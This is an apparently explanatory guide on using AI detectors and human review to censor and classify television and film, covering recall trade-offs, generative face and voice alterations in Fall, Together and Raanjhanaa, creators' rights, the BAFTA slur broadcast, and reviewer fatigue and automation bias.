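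These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well score higher. The test is also a limited guide for broadcasters. A senior colleague scored the moderators by checking a sample of their decisions, which could overstate how well they did. The models labelled whole clips, but a compliance editor needs to know exactly where a word begins and ends.

The biggest difference is that 55 per cent of the videos belonged to the category under test, a far higher share than in most television. Judging by the scores, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged about 23 per cent of the harmless videos. At the same error rates, its precision would fall from 84 per cent to below 20 per cent on a programme in which only one minute in twenty contained relevant material. A vendor's precision figure is therefore of little use without the share of relevant material in the test.

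### Why reviewing the flags never finds the misses

In an invented example, a channel has 1,000 archive episodes of 50 minutes each, with 20 relevant moments in each episode. A reviewer takes 20 seconds to judge a flag. The operator can choose between two settings of the detector:

| | 95% recall, 50% precision | 99% recall, 20% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant moments found | 19,000 | 19,800 |
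| False flags | 19,000 | 79,200 |
| Total flags | 38,000 | 99,000 |
| Time to review them | 211 hours | 550 hours |
| Relevant moments missed | 1,000 | 200 |

Watching all the episodes would take 833 hours, so either setting saves time. But at 95 per cent recall, the 38,000 flags leave out 1,000 moments that should have been flagged. A reviewer who judged every flag perfectly would still miss them all, and so would a second reviewer working from the same list. If the misses fall at random, about 640 of the 1,000 episodes contain at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent), even though the screen shows every flag as resolved.

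Raising recall to 99 per cent reduces the number of episodes with a miss to about 180, but the extra reviewing takes 25 minutes for each additional moment found. Twenty seconds per flag is also optimistic, because deciding whether a slur is an insult may require watching the whole scene. If one flag in ten takes two minutes, the review takes 317 hours at 95 per cent recall and 825 hours at 99 per cent, which is almost as long as watching everything.

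A person who watches everything with the 97 per cent recall of Levi and colleagues' moderators would still miss 600 of the 20,000 moments, more than the detector misses at its 99 per cent setting. It is better for a person to watch each episode in full with the detector's flags on the timeline. If the person and the detector failed independently, the person would miss only 3 per cent of the detector's 1,000 misses, or 30. The true number would be higher because both struggle with mumbled words.

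This is worth the money for a daytime broadcast, because nobody can remove a word once it has aired. It adds 622 hours to the flagged review at 95 per cent recall. At £40 an hour, that costs about £24,900, or roughly £26 for each extra moment found. Even the flagged review may be unnecessary for a catalogue of adult dramas where a stray swear word breaks no rule.

A company that can't watch every episode should at least watch a random sample to measure how much its detector misses. Watching 50 episodes takes about 42 hours. If the viewer finds that the detector missed 50 of the 1,000 moments that needed censoring in those episodes, recall is about 95 per cent, give or take a point and a half. The margin is wider if the misses cluster in a few episodes. The sample gives a good idea of how many misses remain in the other 950 episodes, but somebody would still have to watch those episodes to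 find them.

### Choosing a treatment, and avoiding needless cuts

| Treatment | When it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mute | A single word, when the dialogue has its own track | It starts late and leaves the first consonant audible, or it silences the music as well |
| Bleep | Comedy or factual programmes where viewers may know that somebody swore | It covers too little of the word, or makes a harmless word seem obscene |
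| Blur | Nudity or a gesture in a shot that the story needs | It slips when the subject moves |
| Cut | A longer passage, or one where both sound and picture break the rules | It removes something that a later scene depends on |
| Age label, warning or later slot | Material that the rules allow for some audiences | It has no effect on material that the rules forbid in that slot |

A blur slips for the same technical reasons here as when it hides a witness, but the result is usually a complaint rather than a danger. Software can also generate a milder word in the actor's voice, but that raises questions of consent that muting the original word avoids.

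Potentially offensive material doesn't always have to be removed. Channel 4's *Harm and offence* advises producers that they may need to add footage or a voice-over that provides context, or a warning before the programme. Either could make a disturbing scene acceptable late in the evening, though not the F-word at breakfast time.

Needless cuts are also errors. If the detector in the example muted everything it flagged, each episode would lose 19 harmless moments at the 95 per cent setting and about 79 at the 99 per cent setting, which is more than 1.5 a minute. Review removes most of these, but if the reviewer wrongly accepted 2 per cent of the false flags, 380 needless cuts would remain at the 95 per cent setting and almost 1,600 at the 99 per cent setting.

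Viewers rarely report needless edits because they never heard what was removed. These edits can still do harm. Bleeping an ordinary word in an interview makes the speaker appear to have sworn, and muting every slur in a documentary about racism may hide what people said to the victims. The reviewer should therefore record needless edits as well as missed ones, and be as free to restore a line as to remove one.

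### Watching the result and approving it

On 2 May 2026 the British channel ITV2 showed *Gordon Ramsay's Food Stars USA* at 8.25am. Someone had removed the swearing from the soundtrack, but the optional subtitles still contained the F-word and a variant of it. ITV2 said the company had created the subtitles from the wrong version of the programme because of human error. Ofcom's *Gordon Ramsay's Food Stars USA* (2026) records a breach of the rule against broadcasting the most offensive language before the watershed.

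ITV2 argued that very few children were likely to have seen the subtitles and asked Ofcom to treat the matter as resolved. Ofcom refused, partly because the programme was pre-recorded and the channel could have checked it before broadcast. ITV2 had already introduced new checks for mismatched versions, but only after making these subtitles.

A speech detector would not have flagged anything in that soundtrack. The reviewer should therefore watch the exported version with subtitles on, then check any dubbed or audio-described tracks, because each may still contain a word that was removed from the main soundtrack. They should also watch at least 30 seconds before and after every edit, because a mute may work technically but leave a character laughing at a joke the audience didn't hear.

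Who must approve a version may depend on what remains in it. The BBC's *Harm and Offence* guidelines require the head of the channel to approve any use of the strongest swear words, and a divisional director or their delegate to approve the strongest racist language. An approver therefore needs a list of the strong material still in the programme as well as a list of the cuts.

### How film classifiers use automation

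Classifiers decide which audiences a programme suits, without changing it. The BBFC first used AI to help classify a catalogue in the months before the streaming service HBO Max launched in Britain in March 2026. The tool highlighted issues such as violence, nudity and language, and the BBFC's compliance officers decided every rating and the accompanying advice (Roseveare, 2026, *BBFC deploys AI tool to classify HBO Max library*). Broadcast reports that the BBFC had previously tested the tool on its nine main content issues.

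The BBFC finished in six months and estimates that the job would previously have taken 1,570 officer working days. Six months contain about 125 working days, so 13 officers could have done the same work in that time without AI. To calculate how much time the tool saved, the BBFC would have to give the number of officer days it actually used. Roseveare does not report whether the officers watched each programme in full. If they watched only the flagged scenes, a violent scene that the tool missed could not have affected the rating.

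Netflix's arrangement with the BBFC divided the work the other way round. Netflix staff watched the entire catalogue and tagged sex, violence and bad language, then an algorithm turned the tags into ratings, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix adds BBFC rating to all UK content*. The BBFC has audited the ratings since the partnership began in 2019. Netflix now generates them in-house under a long-term agreement, and the BBFC audits a proportion each month. HBO Max is due to move towards rating its own programmes too, according to the BBFC.

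Australia gives software more formal authority. It has approved classification tools from Netflix, Amazon and Spherex for films and series, and a fourth tool for games. According to Australian Classification's *Develop and use classification tool*, the tools' decisions count as those of the national Classification Board. A person may still have classified the content, since Australian Classification's *Classification tool ratings* defines a tool as something that lets "a person or artificial intelligence" do so.

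In 2024–25 the three film tools made 7,254 decisions, while the Classification Board made 829. The Board can revoke and replace a tool's decision if it would have chosen a different rating or different advice for viewers. It checked 87 of the tools' decisions thoroughly and overturned 50. It changed only the advice in 31, lowered the rating in 11 and raised it in eight, so among these the tools were too strict slightly more often than too lenient.

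The Board overturned 57 per cent of the tool decisions it checked, and a similar share, 49 of 79, of the accredited classifiers' decisions it checked thoroughly. Neither percentage is an error rate, because the Board mainly chooses decisions that look wrong or have attracted complaints. A thorough check of 300 randomly chosen tool decisions would give the tool's true error rate to within about six percentage points.

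## Censorship by rewriting the picture or the voice

A company can replace forbidden material instead of removing it. Software can make an actor appear to say a milder word, dress someone who was naked, or give a character a different face. Viewers are much less likely to notice these generative alterations than ordinary censorship. They can hear a bleep, see lips moving in silence when a word is muted, and may notice that a conversation doesn't quite make sense after a cut. When a replacement is done well, viewers believe that the actor said the new word and that the director wanted it.

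A reviewer therefore needs the original alongside the altered version, as with an artificial face that hides a witness.

### How the software changes a line or a face

To replace a spoken word, either the actor records a milder line or a voice model built from the actor's recordings generates it. Software then tracks the actor's head through the shot, works out which mouth shapes the new sounds need, generates a matching mouth and jaw, and blends them into each frame. The eyes, hair and background usually stay unchanged. Finally, a sound mixer matches the new line to the scene's echo and background noise.

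A word is easier to replace when the substitute has similar mouth movements. The lips close for "b", "m" and "p", so an open mouth on any of these sounds looks wrong. "Freaking" is a convenient substitute for the "-ing" form of the F-word because both have two syllables and start with the upper teeth on the lower lip, so the software has less to change.

A face swap keeps the filmed person's head movements and expression but generates somebody else's features. Added clothing has to follow the body and fold as it moves. Both can flicker or slip, as a matte can, and repairing these faults makes the alteration harder to notice. High technical quality therefore does not show that the change is acceptable.

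### "Fall": a director changes his own film

*Fall* (2022) is a thriller about two women trapped at the top of a 2,000-foot radio tower. Lionsgate agreed to distribute it in the United States but wanted milder language to get a PG-13 rating, according to *Synthetic Media AI Transforms ‘Fall’ Movie Rating From R to PG-13* (2022). An R rating requires under-17s to bring an adult, while PG-13 only cautions parents. TechSpot reports that Virginia Gardner, one of the two leads, swore freely during filming because she didn't know which rating the film would have.

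The film's budget of about $3 million was too small to reshoot the scenes, according to PetaPixel's *Deepfake Tech Used to Seamlessly Remove Profanities from Movie* (2022). Its director and co-writer, Scott Mann, was also co-chief executive of Flawless, a London company that had developed TrueSync, software for dubbing films into other languages. Mann re-recorded the actors, as *Deepfakes Against Profanity* describes, and TrueSync used models of their voices and mouths to fit the new words. The team replaced more than 30 swear words and changed a few other lines, and the film got its PG-13 rating.

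Mann had a product to promote, so his success is weak evidence of how well the method would work on somebody else's film. The case is still a straightforward example of approval, because the director made the changes himself and the actors took part.

### "Together": a distributor changes a character

*Together* is an Australian horror film in which people's bodies fuse. Alison Brie's character discovers that a man she met in town has fused with his husband, and a videotape shows their wedding. The American company Neon bought the film for $15 million and sold the Chinese rights to the distributor Hishow, according to TheWrap's *Neon Pulls ‘Together’ From Chinese Theaters After Unauthorized Censorship*.

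Hishow's version of the horror film *Together* replaced one groom's face with a woman's. PinkNews' *Horror film Together pulled from Chinese cinemas after ‘unauthorised’ editing* (2025) reports that Charlie Lees and MJ Dorning had played the couple, and that audiences in mainland China saw the altered scene at screenings on 12 September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *China Film Edit Alters Gender of Gay Character Via Face Swap* (2025) reports that many viewers noticed the change only after people posted comparisons with the original. Bloomberg described the use of AI as likely, while TheWrap treated it as established.

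The film was due to open across China on 19 September. The state-owned China Film Group postponed the release because of "a change in the film's distribution plan", according to NBC News' *Chinese studio criticized for using AI to make gay couple straight*. On 24 September Neon said it did not approve of the edit and had demanded that Hishow stop distributing it.

TheWrap reports that Hishow withdrew the film at Neon's request. GCN's *Horror film Together pulled from China* reports that the screenings ended before Neon's statement and that Hishow had not commented further. Hishow therefore hadn't explained whether Chinese officials demanded the new face or whether the company made the change hoping to satisfy them.

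### "Raanjhanaa": a studio changes the ending

The Hindi romance *Raanjhanaa* (2013) ends with its hero, Kundan, dying in hospital after being shot at a public rally. On 1 August 2025, Eros International re-released the film in Tamil as *Ambikapathy* with an AI-generated ending in which he survives, according to Open Magazine's *Raanjhanaa’s AI re-release ignites debate over creative rights*. None of the reports mentions a censor or ratings board asking for the change. It was a commercial decision rather than censorship, but it used the same kind of alteration, and of the three cases it caused the most open dispute over who must approve such changes.

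Aanand L. Rai, the film's director and co-producer, said Eros had neither informed nor consulted him. He learned about the new ending from a social-media announcement and planned to ask Eros to remove his name, according to Outlook India's *Raanjhanaa Re-Release*. The Hollywood Reporter India's *Aanand L Rai On AI-Altered Ending of 'Raanjhanaa'* reports that he later called for a consent clause in film contracts. Dhanush, who played Kundan, also objected.

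Eros replied that the new edition was legal and clearly labelled, and that the original remained "untouched and widely available". The Hollywood Reporter India's *'Raanjhanaa': Eros Says 'No Formal Objection' Was Communicated By Dhanush's Team* reports that Eros also said Dhanush's team had sent no formal objection. Some viewers were delighted, and one viewer's comment, "My Kundan is alive", spread widely.

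The dispute was still open in August 2025. Rai and Dhanush were planning legal action, according to Firstpost's *Raanjhanaa AI ending controversy* (2025). Particle.news' *Eros Keeps AI-Edited Raanjhanaa in Theaters Despite Filmmakers’ Lawsuit*, a machine-written summary, adds that Eros had filed a case under the Companies Act, but this needs confirmation. The sections the summary cites concern how a company is run, so such a case might not settle who may alter a film.

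### Saving a scene, or inventing one

Distributors' best argument for altering a scene is that it can save one they would otherwise have to cut. Directors and performers can answer that a cut only withholds their work, while a replacement presents as theirs something they did not make.

| Case | Likely alternative to the alteration | Who agreed | How viewers could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fall* | An R rating, or muted and missing lines | The director, with the actors taking part | No sign on screen, though the press covered it |
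| *Together* | A cut, or no release in China | Neon, which sold the rights, did not | By comparing it with the original |
| *Raanjhanaa* | The original ending | The director did not | The advertising announced it |

*Fall* supports the distributors' position. Muting more than 30 words would have left two frightened women repeatedly and silently mouthing words, and cutting the lines could have spoiled the scenes. The objection about attribution is weak here because the director chose the new words and the actors recorded them.

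The distributors' argument for altering *Together* is better than it might first appear, because the wedding reveals what has happened to the man from the town and the plot might make little sense without it. But the alteration kept the plot by turning a gay couple into a straight one. One viewer on the Chinese site Douban considered queer experience crucial to body horror, "especially in this film". The new face gave viewers no reason to wonder what was missing, as a clumsy cut might have. It also made one of the actors appear to marry a woman in a scene he had played as a marriage between two men. Hishow could also have declined to release the film, which Neon evidently would have preferred to releasing this version.

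*Raanjhanaa* had no scene to save, so Eros relied instead on the label and on the survival of the original. The label is a fairly good answer to the charge of deceiving the audience, since people who buy tickets for an advertised AI ending know what they are getting. It doesn't address Rai's complaint, because a viewer can know that AI made the ending and still assume that the director approved it.

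An alteration is easiest to defend when it softens how a character says something and the people concerned have agreed. Changing who a character is, or what happens to them, needs a much stronger reason and explicit agreement. A milder word can also change who a character is. For example, replacing a racist insult with "freaking" would make a bigot seem merely irritable.

### What directors can control

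The Directors Guild of America (DGA) is the union that negotiates American directors' rights with production companies. Its members ratified a new four-year contract in June 2026, as TheWrap's *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump* reports. The contract amends the DGA's 2023 Basic Agreement, which sets out what happens to later versions of a film.

The DGA's agreement gives the director the right to make any changes a cinema film needs to get a particular American rating. Mann was therefore the right person to change *Fall*, regardless of his stake in the method.

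When a television network requires cuts to a film, the director gets the first opportunity to make them, subject to the production company's approval. Some licences let the network edit the film itself. In that case, the production company must notify the director and require the network or distributor to consult the director if the director asks within five business days. The network and distributor still make the final decision, and they can skip the consultation if there isn't time. The director can therefore argue against a replaced word on network television but can't veto it.

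These rules mostly cover films that have been shortened or reshaped. A director can request an on-screen label when the running time, format or aspect ratio changes, but replacing a word or face changes none of these. The agreement's AI provisions partly cover such edits. Employers may not use generative AI in connection with a film's creative elements without consulting the director, according to the DGA's summary of the 2023 agreement. The union's guide for television directors, *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), describes a 2026 change as "footage is footage", meaning that the director's role is the same whether a camera or a computer created the material.

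The rules are weaker abroad. For a foreign cinema release, the director supervises the edit only if the company adds footage and does the work at its own facilities in the United States. Anyone who buys the film must take on the duties for television versions, but that clause doesn't mention foreign cinemas. A change like Hishow's, made by a foreign distributor for foreign cinemas, would probably fall outside the agreement, so the seller needs to use the licence to restrict alterations.

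### What performers can refuse

SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) requires producers to get American screen actors' consent to digitally alter their recorded performances, unless the performance stays substantially as scripted, performed or recorded. The consent must describe the change in reasonable detail, and the performer must sign or initial it separately from the rest of the contract.

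But the exemptions cover most censorship. A producer needs no consent for changes made to meet stricter broadcast standards or get a rating for a wider audience. The agreement also exempts changes to dialogue or photography that are necessary for sale to a particular market. One example it lists is altering dialogue to suit a country's cultural norms. If a producer breaks the rules, the actor can take the claim to arbitration, which can award only money and can't block the release.

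Members have since ratified a new agreement with 91.4 per cent in favour, according to Screen Daily. It runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists two relevant changes. "Scripted" now covers only a script the performer received by the last day they performed the scene, so a producer can't justify an alteration by rewriting the script afterwards. For productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027, producers will also need consent to dub a performance into another language using a digital replica, an AI copy of the performer.

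The summary mentions no change to the exemptions for ratings and particular markets. It covers only some of the new terms, so a producer should check the full contract before relying on them. If they still apply, American productions would get these answers:

| Change | Director's position | Performer's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Milder word for a lower cinema rating | Has the right to make the change | Not required |
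| Milder word for network television | Consultation, but the network decides | Not required |
| New face for one foreign cinema market | Probably no right if a foreign distributor makes the change | Probably not required if the market makes it necessary |
| New ending for commercial reasons | Consultation on the use of AI | Required if the performance changes substantially |

The first three answers show why following the contract may not be enough. A producer could follow every term in it and still surprise an actor with words the actor would have refused to say.

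### Moral rights in India

Some countries also give creators moral rights, which protect their connection with a work even after they sell the copyright. Under section 57 of India's Copyright Act 1957, an author can seek to stop a distortion or modification that would harm their honour or reputation, or claim damages for it. However, the Act defines a film's author as its producer, so a director who did not also produce the film would have difficulty relying on this section. Rai co-produced *Raanjhanaa*, so his position may be stronger, depending partly on whether the law treats him or a company as the producer.

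Performers have a separate right under section 38B to object to changes that would harm their reputation. The right doesn't cover removing part of a performance for editing or to fit a time limit. The section doesn't automatically exempt replacing part of one, so Dhanush could argue that making his character survive is more than ordinary editing. He would still have to show that the new ending harmed his reputation, which could be difficult if audiences liked it.

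### An approval sequence

People should hear that their work will be changed before anyone puts their face or voice into the software. Even a test clip can make an actor appear to say something they never said, and refusing is harder once a company has paid for the finished shot.

1. **Identify the rule.** The compliance editor writes down the market, the exact words or frames, and the rule they break. If a bleep, cut or different time slot would solve the problem acceptably, the company uses that instead. If no rule requires the change, it is a creative decision and needs approval as one.
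2. **Check the rights.** The distributor gets written permission from whoever sold it the film. Permission to edit for length or censorship shouldn't count as permission to generate new material unless the licence clearly includes it.
3. **Ask the director and performers.** The request gives the original line or a still from the scene, a written description of the replacement, and the markets that will receive it. The company should ask each affected performer for written consent even where the union contract doesn't require it. If a performer refuses, the company should remove the material or leave that market out.
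4. **Make only the agreed change.** The artist works on a copy, keeps the original, and lists the start and end of every alteration. Where possible, the actor records the new line rather than leaving it to a voice model.
5. **Watch both versions side by side.** The reviewer plays the exported version next to the original, in step, and compares the sound separately. For more than 30 replacements like those in *Fall*, watching half a minute on either side of each takes a little over half an hour. The reviewer looks for any change in what happens, who the characters are or how they feel about each other, then checks the lips, subtitles and dubbed tracks. Software can also subtract one picture from the other to reveal changes outside the agreed list.
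6. **Sign off that version.** A named person with editorial authority watches the comparison, reads the consents and any objection from the director, and approves the version for the listed markets. They also confirm any label that local law requires for realistic altered video.

If another country wants the film, the company should start again from the original. Otherwise viewers there may see an alteration that only a different market required.

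## Why a final check misses errors, and how to run one that works

On 22 February 2026 the BBC recorded the BAFTA film awards, Britain's main film prizes, and televised them about two hours later. John Davidson, a campaigner whose Tourette syndrome makes him shout offensive words involuntarily, was in the hall. The BBC and BAFTA had prepared by briefing the audience, writing lines for the host and agreeing to edit out the strongest language, according to TheWrap's *BBC Director General Explains How ‘Sinners’ Slur Made It Into BAFTAs Broadcast* (2026). The editors had two hours and a good idea of what to listen for, but the N-word still reached viewers. None of the reports mentions AI, so this was a failure of people checking by ear.

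### Two failures at the BAFTAs

Davidson shouted the word while the actors Michael B. Jordan and Delroy Lindo were presenting an award, and nobody in the BBC's editing truck heard it. About ten minutes later he shouted it again during Wunmi Mosaku's acceptance speech, and this time the team heard it and cut it.

The successful cut then helped to hide the missed slur. Screen Daily (2026) quotes an account by Tim Davie, the BBC's director general at the time, in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Bafta and others told staff in the truck that somebody had shouted a racial slur, and the editors assumed this was the one they had already removed.

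More reports arrived soon after the broadcast, some of them on social media. The team at the venue didn't believe viewers could hear the word, so the programme stayed overnight on iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service. The Straits Times' *BAFTA racial slur was breach of BBC editorial standards* puts the decision to remove it at around 9.30 the next morning. Davie's letter says the programme came down at 11.47am. If both times are right, it took more than two hours to carry out the decision.

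On 8 April the BBC's Executive Complaints Unit ruled that the broadcast had unintentionally breached the corporation's editorial standards. The unit accepted that the team had not heard the indistinct word, reasoning that the same people had cut the clearer one straight away. It was more critical of the delay on iPlayer. Paul quotes the unit as saying there could be "no certainty that the word would be inaudible to all viewers", and TheWrap (2026) reports that the unit found the long availability had aggravated the offence.

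Ofcom had received 129 complaints by 2 March. It closed them because complainants must go through the BBC's complaints process first, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). Ofcom does not appear to have published a ruling on the broadcast since.

The company missed the word, then kept the programme online all night despite having reports of a slur. Better listening might have prevented the broadcast, but it would not have fixed the failure to take the recording down once those reports had arrived.

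### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they reduced the share of searches containing a target from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. In later experiments, making targets rarer raised the miss rate from about 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent.

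There are two possible explanations. People may get worse at telling a target from a harmless item, or they may want more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. The shift towards answering "nothing there" was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, while the ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change.

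As an invented example, suppose every moment of a programme gives the checker some evidence of an error. The evidence averages 0 for harmless moments and 2.5 for real errors, with a standard deviation of 1 for both.

| The checker reports anything above | Errors missed | Harmless moments wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 11% | 11% |
| 2.0 | 31% | 2% |

The checkers in both rows hear equally well. The second may even look better to a manager, because they wrongly report far fewer harmless moments.

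In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, professional searchers such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices. The average effect is probably somewhat exaggerated, since the smaller studies reported larger shifts, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed to include them.

More accurate AI can make this problem worse. If software removes most of the errors, the reviewer spends hours checking clean material and may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. The formula for when a review pays for itself treated this catch rate as fixed. Suppose an upgrade cuts the software's error rate from 5 to 1 per cent, and the reviewer's catch rate drops from 80 to 60 per cent. The share of items that go out wrong still falls, from 1 to 0.4 per cent, but it would have fallen to 0.2 per cent if the catch rate had stayed at 80 per cent.

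Telling people to look harder doesn't seem to be enough. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed to reduce the effect: using eye trackers to show people which parts of the display they hadn't looked at, filming them as they searched, and making them wait before answering.

Boredom may matter too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10 or 50 per cent of searches and attributed most misses to drifting attention. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people just want more evidence before reporting a rare target. But a company doesn't have to settle the question, because it can both plant errors to make them seem less rare and give people breaks.

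### Checkers defer to the software

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by accepting a bleep over a harmless word. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the software didn't flag it.

Wrong AI suggestions can make even experienced reviewers much less accurate. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 40 mammogram cases, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). The paper also mentions an earlier study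 in which wrong prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had caught without it.

Human advice can mislead people in the same way. Gaube and colleagues labelled some human-written advice as coming from an AI, and wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. A "language already cleared" note may therefore be as risky as a timeline with no flags on it. The BAFTA editors' belief that they had removed the slur seems to have had much the same effect.

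Other experiments found much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias of 9.0 per cent in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other. Participants made their own identification before they saw the AI's. The experiment couldn't test errors of omission, which matter most in a final check.

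People may also defer less to AI when doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four had experts doing work like their own, whereas many of the nine used paid online participants with little stake in the answer. But Dratsch's radiologists showed automation bias even though they were experts doing a familiar kind of task, so a compliance editor's experience may not be enough protection.

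The design of the review screen probably matters more than most people expect. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checking an AI's annotations were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Accepting and rejecting a bleep should therefore each take one keypress. If rejecting one requires a typed explanation, more wrong bleeps will stay in. Giving reviewers more time is a less certain remedy, because the evidence on time pressure is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026).

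### How far this applies to watching video

None of these experiments tested people checking television programmes. In a luggage or mammogram search, the picture stays on the screen until the searcher moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with older vigilance research, in which people watched for events that came and went. Watching a programme at normal speed is closer to the vigilance task. The vigilance studies also suggest that people miss a larger share of events when they are rare, though some of the studies used sounds rather than pictures.

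*Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* deals with the effect in moving displays. Caruso and colleagues also describe a test in which people watched for road hazards, and the effect appeared only when the researchers told them after each trial whether they had been right. Reviewers of television programmes seldom get such feedback, so the effect could be weaker for them than in most laboratory studies.

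Most of the experiments used targets in 2 to 5 per cent of searches, while a finished hour of television may contain one error or none. The reviewer of a recorded programme can also pause and rewind. Rare errors and missing flags are likely to cause misses in television too, but a post house can't use the laboratory percentages to predict how many errors its own reviewers will miss, so it has to measure that itself.

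### Planting known errors

A post house can measure a reviewer's catch rate in four steps:

1. Somebody other than the reviewer makes a copy of the programme and adds, for example, 20 errors. They keep a list of the exact times.
2. The reviewer checks the copy in the usual way. They know that some programmes contain planted errors, but not which ones.
3. The person with the list compares it with the reviewer's notes, and shows the reviewer every planted error soon afterwards, including the ones they missed.
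4. An editor corrects the real errors in the proper version. Somebody deletes the copy, so that it can't go to air by mistake.

If the reviewer catches 15 of the 20, the catch rate is 75 per cent. If they also find nine real errors, the programme probably had about 12 (9 ÷ 0.75), so about three remain. The company can then decide whether the programme needs another viewing.

This estimate is rough because only 20 errors were planted. The true catch rate could be from about 51 to 91 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), so one to nine errors could remain. Luck in finding the real errors widens that second range further. If a company plants 100 errors across several programmes and the reviewer catches 75, the range for the catch rate narrows to about 65 to 83 per cent.

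The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. Twenty loud swear words in quiet scenes would produce a high catch rate, but that rate wouldn't show whether reviewers would notice a mumbled slur under applause. A useful set for the early-evening version of the drama might include a half-muted word, a blur that slips for five frames, a subtitle from the uncensored version, and a bleep over a harmless word.

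Planting errors can also help people find the real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among Ls, with a real T on 10 per cent of 250 screens. When the researchers added 50 screens with immediate feedback, the students found more of the real targets and searched about 8 per cent longer before deciding nothing was there. The extra screens worked equally well in one batch or scattered through the task. But when people had to look for two different letters, the benefit depended on how often the researchers had planted each one. Practice at spotting swearing may therefore do little to help a reviewer notice a slipped blur.

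Airports already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tell the screener immediately afterwards. Programme-reviewing software could plant errors in the same way, but it should give feedback only on those errors. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every search made people more reluctant to report a target, probably because it kept confirming that nothing was there. A green tick after every clean scene could have the same effect.

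Even after a clean result on the test copy, someone has to watch the file that goes to air, because an export can introduce new errors. Planting errors in every programme would therefore double the viewing, so it makes more sense to do it in a few programmes each month.

### Checking a random sample

For subtitles and other low-risk items, a reviewer can check a random sample to see whether the error rate is acceptable. If the reviewer finds no errors in a sample of 300, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, because if 1 per cent of the items were wrong, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. When a reasonably large sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate, at the same confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of items checked.

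| Errors found in 300 random items | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |

These limits assume that the reviewer catches every error in the sample. If the reviewer catches 75 per cent of planted errors, the limit for a clean sample rises from 1 per cent to about 1.3 per cent (1 ÷ 0.75).

The sample also has to be drawn from all the material the company wants to judge. Three hundred subtitles from one episode are a poor guide to the next, which may have new names that the software misspells. And an error rate just under 1 per cent could still mean nearly 400 wrong subtitles in a series of 40,000. That may be tolerable for commas, but not for a task that needs full review, such as blurring witnesses.

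### Keeping the first viewing independent

*Trusting the Tool* cites research which found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. A full viewing for a daytime broadcast should therefore begin with the detector's flags hidden. The reviewer watches one part of the programme, logs whatever needs attention, then turns on the flags and checks every difference between them and the log. This adds little time, because the reviewer has to watch the whole programme anyway.

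Hiding the flags also produces two separate lists, which give a rough estimate of how many moments both the reviewer and the detector missed. Suppose the reviewer logs 16 moments that need censoring and the detector correctly flags 15, with 12 on both lists. The detector found 12 of the reviewer's 16, or 75 per cent. If it also found 75 per cent of all such moments, there were 20 (15 ÷ 0.75). The two lists contain 19 different moments, so about one is still in the programme. That is probably an underestimate, since the reviewer and the detector tend to miss the same words.

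If the reviewer had seen the flags from the start, this calculation would be meaningless. The reviewer would probably have agreed with most of them, and the overlap would have made the detector look much better than it was.

### Shift limits

None of these experiments shows how long someone can check video before their attention fades. A cautious starting point would be a break after every 45 minutes and no more than four hours of close checking a day, though these figures are a judgement, not a research finding.

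A post house can then use the results from planted errors to adjust the length of review sessions. For example, if several months of combined results show that reviewers caught 85 of 100 planted errors in their first hour, 82 in their second and 60 in their third, it should end sessions after two hours. One reviewer's results from a single afternoon would be too few to justify such a limit.

If the riskiest material always comes at the end of the programme, the reviewer reaches it when they are most tired. So the frame-by-frame check of an anonymous interview, which takes about two hours, should be the first job of the day, with a break in the middle.

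### A second reviewer

If one reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors, two such reviewers should in theory catch 96 per cent, because the second would find 80 per cent of what the first missed. In practice the gain is smaller, even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are hard for everybody to spot.

Suppose a programme contains ten errors. Eight are easy, and each reviewer has a 95 per cent chance of catching any one. The other two are mumbled words that each reviewer has only a 20 per cent chance of catching. One reviewer would catch 80 per cent overall. Two would catch only about 87 per cent, because both would usually miss each mumbled word.

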